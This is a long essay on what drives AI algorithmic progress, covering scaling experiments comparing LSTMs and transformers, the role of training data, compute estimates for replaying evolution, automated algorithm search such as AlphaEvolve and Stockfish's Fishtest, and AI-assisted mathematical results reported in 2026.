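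Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind. One reader replied that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, with varied release dates and amounts of compute. If methods had stopped improving, later models would have done no better than earlier ones with equal compute, and the regression should have found no progress. The objection is good in principle, but compute and release date rise so closely together in the data that, as the reader conceded, the regression separates their effects poorly.

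The zero in this example also depends on a doubtful assumption, which the team took from earlier papers, that mixture of experts gives a constant factor of 2. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage over dense models grows with compute, and predicts a multiplier above 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its parameters at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another estimate, a multiplier of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates disagree about the size of the advantage, but if either is right, mixture of experts is another scale-dependent improvement. Frontier models would then show progress even against dense transformers, though still none against a mixture-of-experts model of the same design.

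### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to 2023 budgets means extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls such extrapolation heroic and adds that scale dependence might change with scale. A small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimate over that distance. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% narrower or wider, and the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same, the total would range from 485 to 35,860.

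In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice their revised figure. But the share of scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90%, so the concentration of progress in two changes is a more robust finding than its total size.

Poor tuning of old methods could exaggerate the gain. A network's performance depends on many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers but have published very little on how to scale up LSTMs. The team first tried an LSTM with a recommended setting for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout lowered the best loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also searched for a suitable learning rate for each design and tried a two-layer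 LSTM, which did worse at every size. But they couldn't repeat a full search at every scale, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

The short texts used in training could bias the comparison the other way. Each sequence had only 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The transformer's direct access to earlier tokens should help most in long documents, so its advantage might be larger under realistic conditions.

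Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared dense transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that processes a whole sequence in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP each. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. Its compute use grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of attention grows with the square of the length, so xLSTM has more compute left for the rest of the network.

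Some of the team work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, so they had a reason to tune it well. Even so, their largest runs used much more compute than those of Gundlach and colleagues, and the results are evidence against recurrence itself being the cause of the old LSTM's shallow slope. The 352-fold gain is measured against one design from around 2012. If transformers had never appeared, researchers might have improved recurrent networks sooner and achieved part of that gain with them.

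### Better data as a separate factor

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, and their measure would have missed much of the effect of doing so. They scored each model by how well it predicted a fixed collection of web text. Carefully chosen training text may greatly improve a model's answers to exam questions but only slightly improve its predictions of ordinary web pages.

Epoch AI says the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case for treating data as important in its own right. He wants forecasters to split progress into compute, algorithms and data. One of his examples is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better test results. He thinks this is mainly because Qwen3 trained on more text, much of it artificial and aimed at the skills that tests measure. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked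 answers, and Epoch AI reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Millidge argued from experience and offered no measurements, but he proposed that researchers train an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with equal compute, to see where the gains come from.

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a test of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2. They also chose one public collection of text for each year. The earliest was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages from a much larger crawl of the web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP,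 and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data multiplied efficiency by 12.0, and six years of better model recipes multiplied it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, while the joint gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains from better data and better models therefore seem to overlap considerably at this scale, as those from the components did in the ablations. This makes the split between them less certain than it appears from the two separate multipliers.

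The choice of test also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Those sources may not help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a programming test might have reversed the order. For most recipes, Patel and Han tuned only the learning rate, so they think the true uncertainty about the model gains is larger than their error bars.

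These findings conflict less with the 3,360-fold total than they appear to. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it excludes the largest gain. They also searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every combination, which removes Kaplan's mistake from the older recipes. The 2025 recipe, OLMo 2, is a dense model, so the comparison also excludes mixture of experts. The remaining model changes are mostly small ones of the kind that did little in the ablations.

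The benefit of selecting data may also shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, both unfiltered and after standard filters had removed text classed as low quality. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. A network with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Networks with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. They also learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

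The effect appears when a developer has more compute than good text. A strict filter leaves little text, so the model has to train on the same pages many times. For a version of the archive with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that using no filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is ten thousand times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below, so filtering probably still helps at current scales. But filtering's efficiency multiplier seems to fall with compute, while the transformer's rises. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP will therefore tend to make better data look more valuable, relative to better architecture, than it would at larger scales.

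The boundary between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that an algorithm selects the web pages in modern training collections. Another noted that AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games, which would not usually be called progress in data. The distinction is still useful for models trained on the web, because developers can run out of good text even if they keep finding better algorithms.

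### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 reflects all these factors. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy's small open-source project nanochat could match GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

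Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

Only the first factor is based on a measurement, Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rose by about 30% a year. Byrnes chose plausible values for the others so that the full list multiplies to 600. He says that he has never trained a language model, and he invites someone to check the values by experiment. The list is still a useful reminder that cost and compute are different. Without the hardware factor, the rest multiply to 100, or about 1.9-fold a year. The factor of 2.5 for better-fitted software reduces the time a chip takes, but not necessarily the number of operations.

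Byrnes expects this last kind of saving to run out. A program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, and many improvements only recover efficiency lost in a change of hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them reduces the figure to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, training is 1.5 times as efficient as it was the month before, but over the whole period the only gain is the extra chips. Counting this factor of 1.5 as well as the new chips would count the same gain twice. Figures that a reader collected for large training runs support this view, with use of capacity staying between about 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025.

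The same reader objected that the ablations cover only a handful of inventions, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. One of them, the Muon optimiser, might alone double efficiency. A member of the ablation team replied that these methods matter but came after mid-2023, where their study ends. Byrnes later raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since 2018 to about tenfold, not counting the transformer or the Chinchilla correction.

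### What these experiments leave out

All of these comparisons concern pretraining, or models with little further training. Estimates collected by Epoch AI suggest that individual post-training techniques have typically improved models as much as multiplying their training compute by 5 to 30 would. The first reasoning models gained about tenfold on difficult science and mathematics tests, although they also cost more to run. The LSTM experiments measured how gains change with scale for pretraining, but nobody has done the same for post-training. Forethought thinks post-training gains probably grow with scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A very small model never solves a hard problem, so it has no successes to learn from.

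Small experiments may also give a misleading picture of what model research is for. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Millidge, 2026) argues that the main purpose of this research is to remove obstacles to using more compute, and that lowering loss at a fixed budget is secondary. Patel and Han say much the same about their own factor of 3.7.

Depth is a simple example. During training, a correction signal travels back through the network's layers. If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after a hundred layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. These problems would hardly appear in a network with three layers. Since about 2015, designers have let each layer add its output to a running total instead of replacing it, which keeps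 the signal usable through many more layers.

A similar problem affected the old LSTMs, whose signal had to travel back through the text one token at a time. Attention gave the signal a direct path. In this case researchers have measured the gain from removing the obstacle, and the multiplier was modest in small runs and large when extrapolated to larger ones.

Millidge describes several later changes in the same terms. In big networks, attention scores can grow so large that training fails. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to calculate them, but it has little effect on a small model's loss. Other changes reduce the memory that attention needs for each earlier token, which helped developers extend the text a model can process from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Mixture of experts let them build models with about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest dense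 models have hundreds of billions.

An ablation at 3.6 million parameters would give QK norm a multiplier of about 1, but no multiplier can be calculated for a run where training fails without it. Millidge suspects that most obstacles are less abrupt, starting as small inefficiencies that compound as networks grow. If so, the fixes for them are scale-dependent improvements, whose value depends on compute continuing to grow. To measure that value, developers would have to train large models with the old components, paying for runs they expect to go badly.

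## Using cheap computation to search for better algorithms

People designed nearly all the methods compared so far. If computers could find such methods by trial and error, compute could replace insight as well as exploit it. The argument that they can runs as follows:

1. Any algorithm can take the form of a program, so a computer can generate candidate algorithms by generating programs.
2. For many tasks, a computer can score a candidate automatically by running it and measuring the result.
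3. Evolution produced human intelligence through blind variation and selection, with no understanding of how minds work.
4. A search with enough compute could therefore find excellent algorithms, perhaps even for general intelligence, without anyone having the ideas first.

Most of the disagreement is about how much compute is enough. Trying every program is hopeless, since there are about 10²⁴¹ possible strings of only 100 bytes. Evolution can't have tried every DNA sequence either. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, while a stretch of DNA just 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. So some kinds of search can evidently find good designs after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

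### How much compute evolution used

Cotra's 2020 forecast, the one Yudkowsky attacked, included an estimate of the compute needed to repeat evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, and that the average one did about as much computation as a tiny worm, or 10⁴ FLOP a second. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP a second in total, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years (about 10¹⁶ seconds).

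This is 10¹⁵ times 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount larger than the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, closing the gap would take over twenty years. If the budget stayed fixed and chips improved by 49% a year, it would take almost ninety.

Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated the number of neurons in all animals by multiplying 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to allow for other animals. They concluded that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Their inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ at the low end. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so Cotra's total is towards the bottom of their range.

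Engineers might need much less computation than evolution did. Evolution wasn't directed toward intelligence, much of its selection was for other traits such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

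Other corrections raise the estimate. Both calculations count only the nervous systems and leave out the environment in which the animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists proposed totals for simulating the Earth of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on thermodynamics, and 10⁶⁰ FLOP, if every molecule is simulated. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism would be useful. An artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature.

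The corrections in both directions are so large that the figure of 10⁴¹ can't be used to predict dates. At most, it suggests that literally rerunning evolution is far out of reach, and that the argument depends on finding a much more efficient search.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom also question whether our own existence shows that evolution can reliably produce intelligence. Even if evolution produced intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that it had produced them, just as they would if it succeeded on nearly every planet. This is an observation selection effect, because only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to make the observation. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, a computer might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before one run produced intelligence.

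The seriousness of the problem depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence is no evidence about how reliably it does so. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. If reliable evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, its odds against the alternative rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This resolves the problem, but it would also outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find that objectionable.

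A more ordinary reply is that some of the abilities behind intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also developed considerable intelligence separately from our line. Our existence doesn't guarantee that other animals would evolve these abilities, so the fact that they did is evidence that at least these steps are not extremely hard. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and evolving those nervous systems might have been the unlikely step. Their brains might also work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human-level reasoning.

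*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* lists an estimate by Ege Erdil that selection effects could add as many as six orders of magnitude, for a total of 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The success of language models makes this dispute less important for forecasting AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's central forecast of the 2050s is no longer plausible because progress has been faster. Developers got this far with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute, although they benefited from evolution because their models learned from text written by evolved minds.

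### Propose, score, select

Most automated searches for algorithms repeat the same loop:

1. Start with one or more working programs, even very poor ones.
2. Propose new candidates by changing or combining existing ones.
3. Run each candidate on test problems and give it a score.
4. Keep the better candidates, discard most of the others, and return to step 2.

Selection lets a search succeed in far fewer attempts if partial solutions earn partial credit. Suppose a good algorithm needs 20 separate changes, and a random proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of making any particular one. A search that gives credit only to the finished algorithm would need about 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, and the search keeps it, about 20,000 attempts are enough. Many real improvements fall between these extremes, because some changes help only in combination.

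The total computation a search needs is the number of candidates times the computation needed to score each one. A sorting program takes a fraction of a second to test, while a new design for a language model might need a training run that costs thousands of dollars. Researchers can reduce the number of candidates by restricting the search to promising programs, but then they have supplied part of the answer themselves.

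Researchers can use less compute per candidate by running smaller tests, but they may then choose the wrong winner. A search that trained only tiny networks would probably reject QK norm, which prevents failures in large ones. It would also undervalue any method that performs poorly at small scale but improves quickly with scale. Noise can also mislead the search. If 10,000 equally good candidates each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be almost 40 points above average purely by chance.

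### Early searches and the random baseline

Neural architecture search applied this loop to designing neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for others, and rewarded it when those designs labelled images accurately. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard set of small images, slightly lower than that of a comparable network designed by people.

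Later studies showed that much of the success of these methods came from the choice of search space. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that picking designs at random did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both an image test and a language test. Their best random method also slightly beat DARTS, another leading method, on the language test. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) that leading methods did about as well on average as random choice.

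Random search works well when good candidates are common. In these experiments, people had already chosen the building blocks and how networks could combine them, so the candidates were variations on human ideas, and most of them were good.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, removed most of that help. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The programs began empty, and random mutations filled them with basic mathematical operations. Even for very simple tasks, acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹². The tests were so small that one processor core could evaluate up to about 10,000 candidates a second, but at that rate a random search would still take about three years to try 10¹² candidates.

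Evolution did much better than random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, followed by refinements such as averaging the network's weights over the course of training. The best evolved program told two types of image apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network.

This is good evidence that blind search can find real ideas about learning. But the ideas were decades old, and the algorithms it found performed far worse than the best image networks of 2020. Real and colleagues had also guided the search by choosing operations suited to machine learning, such as matrix multiplication, and by dividing each program into three parts that gave it the basic structure of a learning algorithm.

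### Language models that propose the changes

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model is trained on a great deal of working code, so its suggestions are much more likely to run and to make sense. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced FunSearch, which repeatedly gives such a model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write another.

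One test of FunSearch was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line, where lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions, with three positions along each, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It searched for a short program that decides which points to add first, because there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ sets, too many to search directly. People wrote the rest of the code. Runs used on the order of a million suggestions from the language model, and only four of 140 runs found the larger set.

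DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, extended the method from single functions to whole files of code:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code it changes | 10 to 20 lines | Hundreds of lines |
| Suggestions from language models | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips |
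| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

Because the proposals were better, each test could use much more computation. The last row also suggests that AlphaEvolve's success depends on what its language models have learned, as well as on how many candidates it tries.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the standard comparison, needs 49. When the new method is applied recursively to n × n matrices, the number of steps grows roughly as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

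Google already uses some of its results. A new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and faster code for one operation cut the training time of its Gemini language models by 1%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at that rate. The gain is modest, but it came from one search, and many others can run at the same time.

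### A machine-made rule for learning

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind searched for a reinforcement-learning rule, which determines how a program changes after it sees the results of its actions. The rule was itself a neural network. Many copies of a learning program used it to practise on 57 Atari video games, and the system calculated which small changes to the rule would have made those programs score higher. The system therefore improved one rule step by step, instead of proposing thousands and discarding most of them.

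The resulting rule beat all the published hand-designed ones on the Atari games and on ProcGen, a set of games that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues say that discovering the best rule took about 600 million steps per game, as much practice as three ordinary experiments. That is little effort compared with the years people had spent trying out rules by hand.

The quality of the rule depended heavily on the tasks used in the search. When the team ran the same search on 57 simple grid puzzles, the resulting rule did much worse on Atari. Adding more varied games gave a better rule. People still chose what kinds of prediction the learning programs should make, but the search determined what some of those predictions meant. This is stronger evidence than *AutoML-Zero* because the search found a method better than the ones people already had, rather than rediscovering them.

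### Stockfish: human ideas, donated compute

Since 2013, developers of the Stockfish chess engine have used automated matches to select among changes that people propose. A volunteer writes a change, and a system called Fishtest runs games between the new version and the old one on computers lent by other volunteers. The developers wrote in the release notes for version 17.1 that reliable testing resources are key to the engine's progress.

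Small gains take many games to detect. By the Elo formula, an advantage of 2 points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. If half the games end in draws, it takes about 60,000 games for that difference to reach two standard errors, and four times as many for an advantage of 1 point. Fishtest saves games by checking the results as they come in. It compares two hypotheses, that the change helps slightly and that it doesn't, and stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other. A change that passes in fast games usually has to pass again in slower ones, which guards against improvements that work only with little compute.

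Erdil and colleagues used this record to estimate how research effort turns into efficiency. They fitted the equation

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the engine's efficiency, I is the number of tests completed per day, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra testing helps at a given moment, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the engine gets better. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%.

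The ratio λ/β, about 0.83, gives the long-run return to research. If testing grew by 10% a year indefinitely, efficiency would eventually grow by about 8% a year. Dividing efficiency's growth rate (55% a year) by testing's (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times as high. This simpler method is valid only if progress has already settled into its long-run pace, and according to the fitted equation, Stockfish's had not.

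The same paper gives rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, with the number of publishing researchers as the input:

| Field | Long-run return | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

A return above 1 means that efficiency eventually grows faster than research effort. But each of these estimates relies on a single average rate of progress, and the one for satisfiability solvers is largely an assumption. Its rate, a doubling every two years, is based on the time-leap experiment's finding that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

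The Stockfish estimate is better because it has 255 data points, and the link between testing and progress is statistically significant. Erdil and colleagues warn that progress could also increase testing, if volunteers lend more computers when progress looks promising. The sudden gain from neural networks in 2020 also complicates the fit.

The number of tests also depends on both compute and ideas, since every test needs a computer and a change to try. If the volunteers lent twice as many machines but proposed nothing new, Fishtest could only test the same changes more precisely. For version 18, Stockfish's developers thanked contributors for the research behind a new network design that gives the engine information about which pieces are under threat. The record therefore supports the limited claim that compute is very good at sorting human ideas when each has a small and uncertain effect.

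### A spanning-tree algorithm from an AI model

In 2026 AI models began to supply ideas that experts had sought for decades. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns that need cables, given the cost of each possible link. A simple method sorts the links by cost and takes them in order, skipping any link between towns that are already connected. With m links, sorting takes roughly m log₂ m steps.

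Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains how close people had come to the ideal, a number of steps proportional to m. A method that makes random choices achieved it in the 1990s. The best proven bound for a deterministic method, which makes no random choices, was larger by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most about 4 for any network that could exist. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra at its highest effort settings. They checked the result, then simplified and clarified it.

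The practical saving is fourfold at best, and complicated methods often lose that much in overhead. There may even be no saving. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic method and proved that, up to a constant factor, it was as fast as any other method that uses costs only by comparing them. They didn't know how fast that was. If the new algorithm also uses only comparisons, theirs must already have run in linear time. The AI model would then have contributed important knowledge, but with an efficiency multiplier of about 1.

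Pettie and Ramachandran's method also searches by brute force. It tries every possible procedure for extremely small networks, keeps the best ones, and uses them as parts of the solution for the large network. This is feasible only because an insight reduced the large problem to very small ones.

The 2026 discovery is hard to classify because the definitions of brute force and insight apply to different stages of it. The algorithm is an insight, but the model that proposed it is a product of brute force, although its training examples included many human insights about algorithms. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that the model tried millions of candidate programs, as FunSearch did.

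Here the machine proposed and people checked, which is also the reverse of how Stockfish divides the labour. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes the same arrangement for another spanning-tree problem. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial, more complicated algorithm, and the human authors simplified it and verified the proofs.

Some AI results seem to go well beyond recombining known methods. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She had expected a more natural construction, and thinks that one may still exist.

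AI models have also proved a limit on how much algorithms can improve. Strassen's algorithm for matrix multiplication has an exponent of about 2.807, which people lowered over the following decades by finding better methods. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's models first reduced the exponent to 9/4 (2.25) and in November proved that no method can have a lower one. Searching with more compute therefore can't reduce the exponent further, though it could still find methods that are faster on matrices of practical size.

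### Ten thousand agents and a disputed idea

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result looks much more like brute force. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, using a model not available to the public, found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that the agents ran for 88 hours and then spent 17 more on formal verification, which puts a proof into a form a computer can check.

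If all the agents worked throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The computer check served as the score in the loop. It is completely reliable, but it doesn't measure how close a failed proof is to being right. The model, and perhaps the people directing it, therefore had to judge which partial arguments were worth pursuing.

OpenAI and outside researchers disagree about whether compute also supplied the central idea. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their research. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI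 denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects what the proof shows about compute and insight. If the agents found the method themselves, a large search produced an idea that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. If somebody pointed them to it, people supplied the insight, and the compute was used for the long, difficult work of making it succeed. Even a short hint can save a great deal of compute. A search with 1,000 plausible approaches and no way to rank them would need, on average, about 500 times as much work as one that started with the right approach.

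In November, Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. They also relied heavily on AI. Their success shows that two mathematicians working closely with AI models could solve the problem, but it doesn't show where OpenAI's method came from. A better test would be to give the same system another famous problem on which no promising unpublished work exists, and to record every suggestion people make during the work.

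## Whether finding better algorithms itself requires compute

Searches such as AutoML-Zero, and the test games used to develop Stockfish, use compute to find better methods. If human researchers also depend on compute to find them, hardware is responsible for some of the progress credited to algorithms in engine swaps and retraining experiments. A shortage of chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

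In 2013 Robin Hanson described a coincidence on the blog Overcoming Bias that points in this direction. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, a rate few other useful technologies could match, yet algorithms seemed to have improved at a roughly similar rate. For example, over 25 years, hardware made one common type of equation system 10,000 times faster to solve, and software made it a million times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 60% of the combined gain, almost the same share as in Grötschel's production-planning problem.

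The similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms are odd because huge, tightly coordinated companies make hardware, while Hanson thought algorithms came mostly from many small artisans who copy one another. He considered four explanations. Both technologies are digital, but plenty of other digital technologies improve more slowly. Engineers in both fields use better software, but they don't give it much of the credit. Better algorithms might drive hardware progress, though Hanson had never heard anyone say so. He found it most plausible that hardware progress drives algorithm progress, because decent ideas are always plentiful but people can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines.

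The coincidence may be weaker than it looked. Some of Hanson's examples came from a draft of Grace's collection, which covers fields where people had kept good records. Sherry and Thompson later found that nearly half of textbook algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

### Three accounts of where algorithms come from

Hanson's two versions of the hardware explanation, and the possibility that good ideas need no hardware at all, make different predictions:

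| Source of better algorithms | The new method on an old computer | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Pure insight | Works well | Algorithms keep improving |
| Known ideas that pay only at scale | Brings little or no gain | Gains end once people have adopted the ideas that suit existing machines |
| Ideas found through experiments | Works well, but people with old computers would have struggled to find it | Gains slow, because researchers can't run more or larger tests |

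Each account fits some of the evidence. Kadane's method for finding the stretch of numbers with the largest sum needed no experiments and would have helped on any computer. The satisfiability solver MapleSat19, which was the best solver only on a modern computer, looks more like an idea that helps at scale. Stockfish 8 fits the third account. It could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1997, but its developers chose many of its features by playing more test games than anyone could have run in 1997.

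Hanson also proposed testing whether hardware drives algorithmic progress by comparing parallel algorithms with sequential ones. By 2013, computers were no longer getting much faster at sequential steps, but the number of steps they could do in parallel was still growing. If hardware drives progress, parallel algorithms should keep improving while progress on sequential ones slows. The shift from LSTMs to transformers fits this prediction, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Hanson also concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains on their own.

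### What published innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two well-documented language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations its developers used and how powerful their hardware was. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the requirement doubled every year.

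If the compute needed to develop an algorithmic innovation doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold over five years. The compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, which would amount to more than 3,000-fold over the same period, so developing an innovation would take a shrinking fraction of the compute available to laboratories.

Barnett also asked what would have happened if a government had capped research compute. Half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

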